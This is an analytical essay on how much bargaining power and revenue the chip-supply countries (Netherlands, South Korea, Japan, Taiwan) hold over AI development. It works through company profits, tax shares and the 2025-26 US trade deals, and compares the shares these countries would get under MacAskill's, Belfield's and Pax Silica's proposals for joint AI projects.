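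A country with such beliefs might also fear being left out, which would weaken its position. Suppose exclusion from advanced AI lowered the Netherlands' fallback by another 300, to −330, because its companies couldn't compete or its security depended on others. Its share would be only 37.5 out of 1,000, or less than 4 percent. So the belief that AI will be extremely powerful helps a chokepoint holder if it mainly raises the value of cooperation, but hurts the holder if it mainly makes exclusion worse.

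The United States would presumably accept greater costs too. If it thought a refusal might decide who controlled the technology, it could threaten measures that would be disproportionate in a dispute over export licences, such as withdrawing from the defence of an ally. The cost of 30 would then rise along with the value of the project.

A Dutch halt in EUV deliveries would take about a year to affect the supply of accelerators, so if the United States expected to succeed within two years, the halt would affect only the second year. Threatening to withhold memory or packaging would be more useful at that stage, but those inputs are controlled by South Korea and Taiwan, the two countries with the most to fear from losing American protection.

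## How much do the chip countries earn from AI today?

The chip countries' companies already earn a great deal from AI, but the ones that would be hardest to replace don't always earn the most. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix, which has two rivals in high-bandwidth memory, made about ten times as much operating profit as ASML, which has no rival in EUV machines. Shareholders, many of them foreign, get most of this money, and governments get much less.

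Governments have also bargained directly with Washington. In the trade deals of 2025 and 2026, the chip countries mostly paid to keep their access to the American market.

### Six companies' profits

Gross margin is the share of sales left after production costs. Operating profit is the amount left after production, research and overhead costs, but before interest and tax.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating profit | Operating margin |
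|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | July–September 2026 | €11.7 billion | 57.5% | about €5.2 billion | about 44% |
| TSMC | July–September 2026 | NT$1,494 billion | 66.4% | NT$877 billion | 58.7% |
| SK Hynix | July–September 2026 | 104.6 trillion won | above 80% | 83.3 trillion won | 80% |
| Samsung (chip division) | October–December 2025 | 44 trillion won | not published | 16.4 trillion won | 37% |
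| Tokyo Electron | Year to March 2025 | ¥2,432 billion | 47.1% | ¥697 billion | 29% |
| Nvidia | Year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | 71.1% | $130.4 billion | 60% |

The ASML profit is an estimate based on the company's gross margin, which works out at €6.7 billion (Nordqvist 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*), and its spending on research and overheads, which was roughly €1.5 billion a quarter at the start of the year. The TSMC margins come from Park Ji-eun (2026), *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, and the SK Hynix figures come from Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*.

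The companies' figures cover different periods, which matters most for Samsung because its figures predate much of the rise in memory prices. Samsung's figures also cover its whole chip division, since it doesn't publish a profit for memory alone. SK Hynix had an operating margin of 58 percent in the same quarter. All six companies also sell products that have little to do with AI.

### Does profit follow indispensability?

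Suppose ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix were equally indispensable and shared their combined operating profit by the Shapley value. Each would get a third, in good years and bad. Converted into dollars, the actual shares were roughly these:

| | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 10% | 6% |
| TSMC | 60% | 29% |
| SK Hynix | 30% | 65% |

SK Hynix's share more than doubled during that year, even though no rival supplier of EUV machines emerged and processor makers kept their know-how. Its revenue more than quadrupled, and since new memory factories take years to build, most of the increase must have come from higher prices.

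SK Hynix lost about 1.8 trillion won in the third quarter of 2023. A year later it made 7 trillion won, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*. DIGITIMES's *SK hynix Announces 3Q25 Financial Results* gives 11.4 trillion won for the third quarter of 2025, an unusually high margin of 47 percent. There were three large memory makers throughout, so the number of suppliers can't explain the rise in profit.

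Spare capacity explains it much better. Suppose AI companies want 100 units of memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can supply 57, 22 and 21, in line with their market shares. Buyers need every unit, so they can't threaten to drop any of the three. Now suppose capacity grows by 30 percent while demand stays the same. The makers can supply 74, 29 and 27, and buyers could do without either Samsung or Micron, though not both. Those two then have to lower their prices to keep their orders. SK Hynix would still have some bargaining power, because without it buyers would be 44 units short.

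SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, though memory makers have misjudged their own market before. Nam reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. To the extent that these agreements fix prices, SK Hynix has used the shortage to secure income that could continue after it ends.

TSMC's profits fit its position better. Its operating margin rose from about 51 to 58.7 percent in a year, a large increase but far smaller than SK Hynix's. Staying ahead also costs money. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a slight fall in gross margin since the previous quarter to the new 2-nanometre chips.

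Nvidia's gross margin is well above ASML's, even though AMD sells competing accelerators and Google and Amazon design their own. Part of the reason is that many AI developers have written their programs for Nvidia's chips and would have to adapt them to use another company's. The shortage of packaging and memory also helps Nvidia. Its rivals need the same supplies, so a customer who wants to switch may find that AMD can't deliver enough chips.

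Nvidia also sells directly to the companies that want AI accelerators most. If ASML charges TSMC less for a machine than TSMC would have paid, and TSMC does the same when it makes chips for Nvidia, Nvidia can keep much of the money the other two gave up. ASML's low prices therefore don't necessarily make AI cheaper for the people who use it.

Tokyo Electron has the lowest margin in the table, despite making nearly all the coating machines that work alongside EUV. It also competes with Lam Research and Applied Materials in etching and deposition machines, and its published margin covers both businesses. ASML's margin also combines different products, and its EUV machines earned less than its older models for years after their launch.

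### Why doesn't ASML charge more?

By Patel's figures, an EUV machine costs about $340 million. If ASML doubled the price of all 65 machines it planned to make in 2026, it would bring in another $22 billion a year. Its customers could afford the increase, since two of them, TSMC and SK Hynix, together made about $90 billion in operating profit in one quarter.

One possible explanation is that ASML has to keep selling to the same few customers for decades. Five companies buy most of its EUV machines. They can't turn to another supplier, but they can put off buying the newest model because most of the machines they already own still work. In 2024 Kevin Zhang, a TSMC executive, said he disliked the price of High-NA EUV, ASML's latest and most expensive type of machine, and that TSMC's next generation of chips didn't need it.

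Customers also helped pay for EUV. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23 percent of ASML for about €3.9 billion and promised another €1.4 billion for research. They might have expected reasonable prices in return, which may explain some goodwill in the early years of EUV. This is a weak explanation for prices in 2026, because the three companies later sold their shares at large profits, which seems like enough repayment, and SK Hynix and Micron took no part in the programme.

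Fear of new competitors is a more plausible explanation, although a competitor would take so long to catch up that ASML could probably charge much more for several years first. Some proposals for a rival have little to do with price, so cheaper machines wouldn't remove the motive for them. ORF Middle East, a think tank, wants Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India to develop a competing EUV machine because dependence on one supplier is a strategic weakness. Its plan combines Japanese materials, South Korean factories, Emirati money and Indian engineers, but it includes no cost or timetable, and none of the four countries has a substitute for Zeiss's mirrors.

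Antitrust law can reach these suppliers to some extent, although Akimitsu argues that it can't because they are in foreign or state hands. In 2005, the American authorities fined Samsung $300 million and SK Hynix's predecessor, Hynix, $185 million for fixing memory prices. But those companies had colluded, and American law generally allows a company acting alone to charge whatever it can get. EU law, which covers ASML, forbids dominant companies to impose unfair prices, but such cases are rare and hard to prove. The law may discourage extreme prices without explaining the prices ASML actually charges.

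ASML is also looking for ways to expand even further in 2028 than it had already discussed, according to Nordqvist. A monopolist that wanted to keep its product scarce wouldn't do this. ASML probably holds back because it has a long relationship with its customers and they can wait. But this restraint is a choice, and it may be weakening. ASML's gross margin rose from 51.6 percent to 57.5 percent in the year to September 2026, though sales of profitable upgrades may account for some of the increase.

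These profits are poor evidence of what the Dutch government could obtain for the same machines, because a market price depends on what one more machine is worth, while a government could threaten to withhold them all. Suppose four machines would add 50, 30, 15 and 5 to the value of a project. If ASML wants to sell all four at one price, it can charge only 5 each and earns 20. If it were willing to hold back output, it would sell two at 30 each and earn 60. A government that could withhold all four would bargain over the full 100 and, with one partner and no fallback on either side, would get 50.

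A high profit today could overstate the share a country could claim. SK Hynix's 80 percent margin reflects a shortage, and South Korea could hardly expect a project lasting decades to keep paying 2026 prices.

### How much reaches the state

South Korea shows best how a company's profit divides, because the sums are now so large. The top rate of corporate tax there is 27.5 percent, including local tax. Suppose SK Hynix pays that rate on its whole operating profit, with no tax credits. Suppose also that foreigners own half of its shares, the South Korean holding company SK Square owns 20 percent, and the National Pension Service, the public pension fund, owns 7 percent. These holdings are close to recent figures. Every 100 won of operating profit then divides as follows:

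| Recipient | Won |
|---|---|
| National and local government, through corporate tax | 27.5 |
| Foreign shareholders | 36 |
| SK Square | 14.5 |
| National Pension Service | 5 |
| Other South Korean shareholders | 17 |

The government and the pension fund together get 32.5, and foreign shareholders get more than either one. Shareholders receive some of their portion in cash and the rest as an increase in the value of their shares. Nam reports that SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026.

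The real tax bill is harder to estimate. SK Hynix (2026) reported a net profit of 39.8 trillion won for the quarter, less than half its operating profit, and tax alone can't explain the difference. If its taxable profit was correspondingly lower, it owed about 15 trillion won instead of 23 trillion, and credits for new factories would reduce either figure. Even so, its tax for the quarter could be around a twentieth of the 390 trillion won in national taxes that the government budgeted for all of 2026.

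Workers also share in the profits. Under a 2025 agreement with its unions, SK Hynix pays staff a tenth of its annual operating profit in bonuses. For the third quarter of 2026 that comes to 8.3 trillion won, or about $180,000 for each of some 35,000 employees, although the company spreads the payments over three years. The government then collects a good part of this in income tax.

The Dutch treasury gets a smaller share of ASML's profit. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary* puts ASML's tax rate for 2025 at 17 percent. That rate covers all the countries where ASML operates, and the Netherlands taxes profits from innovation at 9 percent instead of its usual 25.8. ASML's thousands of well-paid Dutch employees also pay income tax, but many of them would earn good salaries even if ASML didn't exist.

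If ASML raised its prices until it collected an extra 20 out of a project's 100, the Dutch government would get at most 3.4 of those 20 in corporate tax at that rate. South Korea would get 5.5 if SK Hynix did the same.

The Netherlands has even had to spend money to keep its hold over chipmaking. Project Beethoven, a €2.51 billion Dutch plan for infrastructure and education, aimed to stop ASML from expanding abroad, according to ORF Middle East. That is more than ASML's worldwide tax bill for 2025, which would be about €1.9 billion if the 17 percent rate is applied to its operating profit of about €11.3 billion. The government can refuse a licence for a machine made in the Netherlands, but ASML can still build its next factory in another country.

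Owning shares is a more direct way for a state to benefit. Taiwan's National Development Fund supplied nearly half of TSMC's capital when the company began in 1987. It still owns about 6.4 percent, while foreign investors own most of the company. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a third-quarter net profit of NT$763 billion, of which the fund's stake represents roughly NT$49 billion. If the fund had kept its original proportion, its stake would represent more than NT$360 billion, though it did receive money for the shares it sold.

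Japan went further with photoresist in 2024, when a state-backed fund, Japan Investment Corporation, bought all of JSR for about $6 billion. The state now takes the profits and bears the risks of one of the world's main photoresist suppliers, and it can influence where JSR builds and whom it supplies without using an export law.

### What governments gave and got in the trade deals

Taiwan, Japan and South Korea all made trade deals with the United States in 2025 or 2026, after President Trump had imposed or threatened high tariffs on their goods:

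| | General tariff | Terms for chips | Company investment | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, January 2026 | 15%, down from 20% | Duty-free quotas for companies that build chip factories in the United States | $250 billion | $250 billion in credit for those companies |
| Japan, July to September 2025 | 15%, instead of a threatened 25% | A tariff no higher than any other country's | No separate total | $550 billion, mostly loans and guarantees from state lenders |
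| South Korea, July to November 2025 | 15%, instead of a threatened 25% | Terms no worse than those of a comparable chip exporter, in effect Taiwan | Part of $150 billion for shipbuilding | $200 billion, with at most $20 billion in any year |

The headline totals exaggerate what these countries gave up. TSMC will own the factories it builds in Arizona, and it had probably planned some of them already. If $250 billion of American factories were worth a tenth less to their owners than the same investment in Taiwan, the sacrifice would be $25 billion. The Taiwanese government loses money on its $250 billion of credit only if the companies fail to repay. A loss rate of 2 percent would cost it $5 billion.

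Japan's pledge has harsher terms. The American president chooses the investments, and the United States may raise its tariffs if Japan declines to fund one. The two countries split the income equally until Japan has recovered its money with interest, after which the United States takes 90 percent. Suppose Japan invests 100 in a plant that earns 20 a year for 20 years, and needs 130 to recover its money with interest. Japan collects 10 a year for 13 years and 2 a year for the remaining seven, a total of 144. The United States collects 256 without putting up the capital. South Korea accepted a similar split.

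In these deals the United States is like Shapley's landlord. It controls access to American customers, which its partners badly want, and takes a share of what those partners produce with their own money.

The chip terms gave Taiwan a tariff exemption that few other countries could have won. A Taiwanese company building an American factory may import 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity free of the tariffs Washington imposes on chips for national security reasons. Once the factory opens, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. For a factory that will process 100,000 wafers a year, the quota is 250,000 wafers during construction and 150,000 afterwards. If each wafer were worth $17,000 and the tariff were 25 percent, the exemption would save the company about $1.1 billion a year at first and $640 million a year later. The Stimson Center notes that Taiwanese companies can avoid these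 tariffs only by investing enough in American production.

But chips had entered the United States duty-free since the late 1990s under a World Trade Organization agreement on technology products. Taiwan's quota therefore preserves part of the duty-free access its companies already had. Most South Korean goods also entered duty-free under a 2012 trade agreement, so a general tariff of 15 percent was better for them than one of 25 percent but worse than the earlier terms.

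The general tariffs have little to do with a country's hold over chipmaking. Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the EU, which negotiates trade for the Netherlands, all ended up with 15 percent. Switzerland, which has no comparable hold, also got 15 percent, and Britain got 10 percent. Taiwan pledged more relative to its economy than South Korea or Japan, although it should have paid the least if indispensability had determined the terms. Its company pledge alone equals about 28 percent of its annual economic output, compared with about 19 percent for South Korea's whole package and 13 percent for Japan's.

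Governments may have received benefits that don't appear in tariff schedules. South Korea won American support for building nuclear-powered submarines, which it had wanted for years. Taiwan depends on American weapons, and officials in Taipei may have thought good relations were worth what they gave up. Nobody outside the talks can say how much of this was due to chips.

The United States sometimes pays chokepoint holders for their position, mainly by subsidising them to build similar factories in America. The Biden administration awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants for this and Samsung about $4.7 billion. A tax credit now also covers 35 percent of eligible spending on such factories. These subsidies go to the companies, and they help make the United States less dependent on Taiwan and South Korea.

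The lower tariffs the governments got in return for their pledges weren't secure either. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise tariffs on South Korean goods to 25 percent because the country's parliament hadn't yet approved the deal. In February the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he had used to impose the general tariffs didn't authorise them. Japan and South Korea kept to their pledges anyway, presumably because the US could still impose tariffs on cars and chips under other laws.

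Taiwan's January agreement with the United States comes closest to a bargain over a chokepoint, but it mostly helps the United States. Under the agreement, Taiwanese companies pay for much of the backup chip production in the United States, and their government guarantees the loans. That production would reduce the share of a joint project that every country with a chokepoint could claim. TSMC's shareholders could still do well, since they will own factories in both Taiwan and the United States, but Taiwan's government will have less to bargain with.

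## What would proposed AI coalitions give the chip countries?

The most detailed proposal for a joint AI project would let the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each buy about 2 percent of it, far less than an indispensable member's Shapley value. They would have a much larger share of the power over the project's main decisions. Taiwan, which makes nearly all the processors, would not be a founding member.

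### MacAskill's project

The philosopher William MacAskill set out this design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He says the paper is closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, and he is sure many of the details are wrong.

The project would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Five of its nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, qualify because they are essential to the chip supply chain.

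| Shareholder | Equity | How it gets the equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion | Yes |
| Other eight founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Free of charge | Apparently only if they join |
| Later buyers | 23% | Buy in stages | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it doesn't attack members and doesn't train the most advanced models without the project's permission. Countries in good standing share half of the 10 percent equally and the other half according to population. Later buyers could include individuals and companies worth more than $1 trillion.

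Members would also need permission to train such models themselves, so Japan and South Korea would give up the option of a rival project like the one in the Oxford blueprint. In return, members could buy the most advanced chips. That is an odd reward for these countries, because nobody could make the chips without them.

### What the equity implies

MacAskill doesn't say how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15 percent. An equal split would give each 1.875 percent. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, Germany would get about 3.6 percent and the Netherlands a little under 1 percent.

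How strong would the United States have to be for 1.875 to match the Shapley value? Suppose the project is worth 100, the United States could earn f without the four chip founders, and earning the rest takes all five countries. Each chip founder then gets a fifth of the rest:

(100 − f) / 5 = 1.875, so f = 90.6

The proposal fits this model only if the United States could secure about 91 of the 100 alone. The earlier example assumed it could secure 60 alone, which gave each holder 8.

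The United States gets 92.5 in the model with a fallback of 91, but only 52 in MacAskill's proposal. The difference goes to the other Five Eyes countries, the countries in good standing and the later buyers, all of whom the model leaves out. If we leave them out of the proposal too, and compare only the American 52 with each chip founder's 1.875, a fallback of 84 fits.

Either figure seems too high for a United States without foreign help, because it makes too few advanced processors and too little HBM itself. An American project that still received Taiwanese chips and South Korean memory could come much closer to 84, at least for a few years, because the EUV machines already in factories would keep running. But the earlier estimate of the Dutch claim, which allowed for those machines, was 5.2, almost three times what MacAskill offers.

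Fear of retaliation could also explain a small share. In the two-party example with an American fallback of 60, the Netherlands would get 1.875 if it would lose 41 in a dispute and the United States would lose 5. MacAskill, who used neither calculation, gives the United States a majority because he thinks the project would otherwise be politically impossible, and because the most likely alternative is one the United States dominates anyway.

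Even 1.875 percent overstates a chip founder's gain, because the founder has to pay for its equity. The earlier project costs 200 and pays out 320 a year later. With a normal return of 10 percent, investors would receive 220, so the surplus is 100. Investors supply all the money but own only 90 percent of the equity, since the other 10 percent is free. If all investors pay the same price, a founder with 1.875 percent pays 4.17 and receives 6. A normal return would have given it 4.58, so it gets 1.42 of the surplus.

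New Zealand would gain the same 1.42 for the same money. The Netherlands would therefore get only the right to invest on these terms in return for its EUV machines.

MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. For a project of that size, a founder with 1.875 percent would pay about $21 billion. His draft treaty allows members to pay in goods or services, and at Patel's price $21 billion would buy about 61 EUV machines, nearly a year of ASML's output. But the Dutch government would have to buy the machines from ASML first. It would do much better if the other founders accepted export licences or priority deliveries as part of its payment. The draft has no rule for valuing such contributions, so a chip country may gain most by bargaining over their value.

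### Votes and kill switches

Votes follow equity, and ordinary decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to set on its values, when to release a model and whether to amend the treaty. These need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany all refuse, only five founders are left and the decision fails.

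The Shapley-Shubik index shows how much this rule is worth. Assume that the United States has enough votes to reach two-thirds by itself, as it might at first. A major decision then needs the United States and any five of the other eight founders:

| | Equity | Power if all vote separately | Power if the chip founders vote as a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 44.4% | 46.7% |
| Four chip founders together | 7.5% | 27.8% | 46.7% |
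| Other four founders together | 7.5% | 27.8% | 6.7% |

Each of the eight smaller founders has 6.9 percent of the voting power when voting separately, almost four times its share of the equity. The chip founders gain a great deal by voting together because their votes are substitutes, and any five of the eight smaller founders are enough. They could lose by negotiating over money as a bloc, however, because their inputs are complements. MacAskill recommends that a small group of democracies form a coalition before approaching the United States, partly to gain bargaining power. This would help the chip founders more with the voting rules than with the price.

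The chip founders' power depends on a rule that is in MacAskill's summary of the design but not in his draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. If the founders hold all the votes at first, the United States has 52 of 67, or 78 percent, and could make even those decisions alone. Selling shares to companies wouldn't change this, because their shares carry no votes. The United States would need another country's support only after other countries bought more than 11 percentage points of the 23 percent on sale.

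But if the treaty measures votes against all the equity, including shares that nobody can vote, the nine founders together have only 67 percent. A major decision needs two-thirds, or 66.7 percent, so any one of the eight smaller founders could block it until other countries bought shares. A Dutch negotiator should probably settle this point before arguing about whether the Netherlands gets 2 or 3 percent.

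The founders would also be able to physically stop the project. Half of the data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries could shut them down with kill switches. If technically possible, the project would encrypt its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and give each founder a part. Unlocking them would take six founders. MacAskill wants these safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the data centers once AGI exists.

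A kill switch would give the Netherlands a kind of power that EUV machines don't, because it would work immediately, even after the project had built AGI.

But New Zealand would have a switch too. If each founder could shut the project down alone, all nine would be indispensable and each would have a Shapley value of 11.1, whether or not it made anything the project needed. The switches are meant for cases where a government seizes data centers on its own soil, but they might fail then because the government could disable them first.

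Forethought's companion note *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for fixing each country's voting power in advance. Otherwise, a country could use advanced technology to increase its population rapidly and claim more votes. Fixed votes would also protect the chip countries. The Netherlands, for example, would keep its votes even if another country learned to make EUV machines.

The chip countries' terms under MacAskill's treaty would be interim. Members would negotiate a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A similar delay helped the Europeans in Intelsat, who expected to catch up with American technology. The chip countries would more likely be in a weaker position when those negotiations began, because the project might already have enough chips or have found other suppliers.

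MacAskill lists several threats that could persuade the United States to join, including withholding EUV machines and processors or supplying them to China instead. He admits that governments are far from considering these today, but thinks they would be more plausible if governments believed AGI was close. He also argues that the threats may not need to be very credible, because joining would require so little of the United States.

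This is a good argument about money, since the Netherlands would get less than 2, compared with the 7.5 it got in the earlier two-party example even with American retaliation. The argument is much weaker about control, because an American president might well give up another 10 percent of the equity rather than let eight foreign leaders turn off data centers in Texas.

### Leaving Taiwan out

MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the Olympics, and buy shares. TSMC is worth more than $1 trillion, so it could also buy shares, but only non-voting ones.

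If Taiwan didn't join, it could still receive free equity as a country in good standing. With about 190 such countries, its equal share and its population-based share would together come to roughly 0.04 percent. The Netherlands would own almost 50 times as much, but would have to pay for it.

An indispensable supplier doesn't have to be a founding member, but the project still has to give it a reason to supply. The simplest model suggests that leaving Taiwan out of the founding group would increase its share. If the United States, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan are all indispensable and bargain separately, Taiwan gets 20 percent. If the other four form a project first and then bargain with Taiwan as one party, Taiwan gets 50 percent.

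Taiwan is unlikely to get a share close to 50 percent, because it depends on the United States for its defence. But if Taiwan keeps supplying chips because it fears losing that protection, then the protection is part of what the United States gives in return for the chips.

MacAskill's plan would also reward TSMC. Governments could promise to buy a very large number of chips in advance, which would make it less risky for TSMC to build more factories. In return, the project would get priority access to TSMC's chips. Most of that money would go to TSMC's shareholders. The Taiwanese government would need a separate deal, perhaps like its January 2026 trade agreement with the United States.

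China's membership would make such a deal harder. Countries in good standing receive a promise that the members won't use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, but China doesn't consider Taiwan a country. China could also buy votes. Its 16 percent of the equity would be more than the shares of the eight smaller founders combined. Taiwan might reasonably refuse to supply chips to a project partly owned by China unless the United States first guaranteed its defence.

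The United States would lose less by leaving Taiwan out once TSMC's American factories could supply the project, though that is still years away.

### Belfield's allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a US-led partnership of governments and companies. It names the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among the likely members, and Taiwan would be a full partner. ASML and TSMC could take part as companies.

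The partners would have no fixed shares and probably no votes. Belfield considers three voting systems: unanimous consent, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contribution. He expects the United States to reject all of them because they could cause deadlock or leave it outvoted. Instead, it would inform or consult its allies and then make the decision itself. The allies could still negotiate terms before joining, raise objections later, and eventually leave.

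Belfield's main model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies, including the Netherlands. Partners belonged to one of three tiers, which reflected how much they paid, how much technology they received, which contracts their companies could bid for, and how early they got the aircraft. The Netherlands joined the second tier by contributing about $800 million to development.

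Such tiers would mainly reward financial contributions if an AI project used them. ASML's machines might not count as a Dutch contribution, because chipmakers pay for them. The Dutch government would have to persuade its partners to give it credit for export licences, much as it would under MacAskill's draft treaty.

The partners would get access to the AI in one of two ways. People in each country could use a model that the project ran centrally, or the project could send a copy of the model's weights to a licensed local company or agency, which could adapt the model to local needs. The second way is worth more to a country that fears losing access, provided the United States can't switch the copy off. Partners could also buy the project's older processors as it replaced them.

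Belfield suggests locating the data centers in the United States, under American security, which would give allies less physical control than MacAskill's design. But Belfield's paper also describes a possible safeguard, as part of a separate plan for controlling advanced chips. Processors could be built to start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature, which Belfield compares to giving out vetoes. The chip countries could ask for this feature in the partnership too.

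The partnership would begin with a pilot project, and its members would decide every year or two whether to build the next, larger set of data centers. A chip country could renegotiate its terms each time, because each stage would need new processors. Renegotiating would suit the Netherlands as long as nobody else made EUV machines. South Korea, whose hold over memory may weaken within a few years, would be safer with a fixed equity share.

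Belfield thinks the chip countries have leverage. If the United States tried to exclude its allies, they could withhold their inputs and use them in a project of their own, together with British and Canadian researchers and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Even if this project never caught up, losing their inputs would slow the American project relative to China's.

He also sees that the threat is weak, because he doubts that the East Asian allies could replace American protection by defending themselves or turning to Britain or France. He concludes only that the leverage might persuade the United States to include its allies properly. In the project he describes, allies would be consulted and given access, but the United States would still make the decisions.

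### Pax Silica

Pax Silica already exists, and its members cooperate on supply chains and investment. They don't build or own an AI model together, so they have no shared surplus to divide.

*Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, including the Netherlands and the European Commission, which signed in June.

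Taiwan has taken part in Pax Silica without signing it. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that Taiwan was a guest at the launch, and TechNews's *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026) reports that it attended the June 2026 summit as a non-signatory. The US State Department told reporters at the time that Taiwanese manufacturing was playing a key role in the AI revolution. As in MacAskill's design, Taiwan is too important to ignore but has no formal place. It negotiated its main chip agreement with Washington separately.

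Pax Silica's commitments are mostly general. Signatories of its founding declaration agree to cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure. A separate statement on AI commits governments to favor growth over strict regulation, and 35 countries had signed it by August, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

In November, ten countries signed another declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists Japan and South Korea among them, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan. The declaration proposes five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026). Neither account suggests that South Korea must supply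 memory chips in a shortage or that the United States must share its AI models.

Pax Silica could come to require more of its members. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some people see it as a "club" whose members could enforce chip chokepoints against outsiders, although the State Department has always presented it as more about AI than chips. In such a club, the Netherlands and Japan would use their export controls to support a common policy led by Washington, and so far nobody has proposed paying them for it.

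Pax Silica has an investment fund, but it is small and may not have spent anything yet. In March 2026 the State Department said it "intends, working with Congress" to provide $250 million in foreign assistance for minerals, infrastructure and factories that support chip supply chains, LatestLY reported. That is less than the price of one EUV machine by Patel's figures. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

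Reports about the fund also cite a much larger figure of $1 trillion. Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026) explains that this is the total assets managed by the participating investors, such as Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. Kuo, in *Trump administration's 'Pax Silica' fund*, instead describes it as investment that the fund could attract from allies, including Japan and South Korea. Most of the investors' assets are presumably already invested elsewhere, but putting 1 percent of them into the fund's projects would supply $10 billion. The United States would administer the group, so Japanese money could pay for projects that American officials helped choose, as under Japan's trade deal.

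The Netherlands does not appear to have gained anything by signing. It attended the launch but waited six months to join with its European partners. Gore-Langton mentions no American concession in return. Negotiators in Congress have reportedly softened the MATCH Act since then, but no evidence links the change to the Dutch signature.

The Netherlands didn't give up much either, since the declaration requires so little. For six months the Netherlands withheld only a signature, while ASML kept shipping machines to American and allied factories. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what Dutch export licences could earn in a real AI project.
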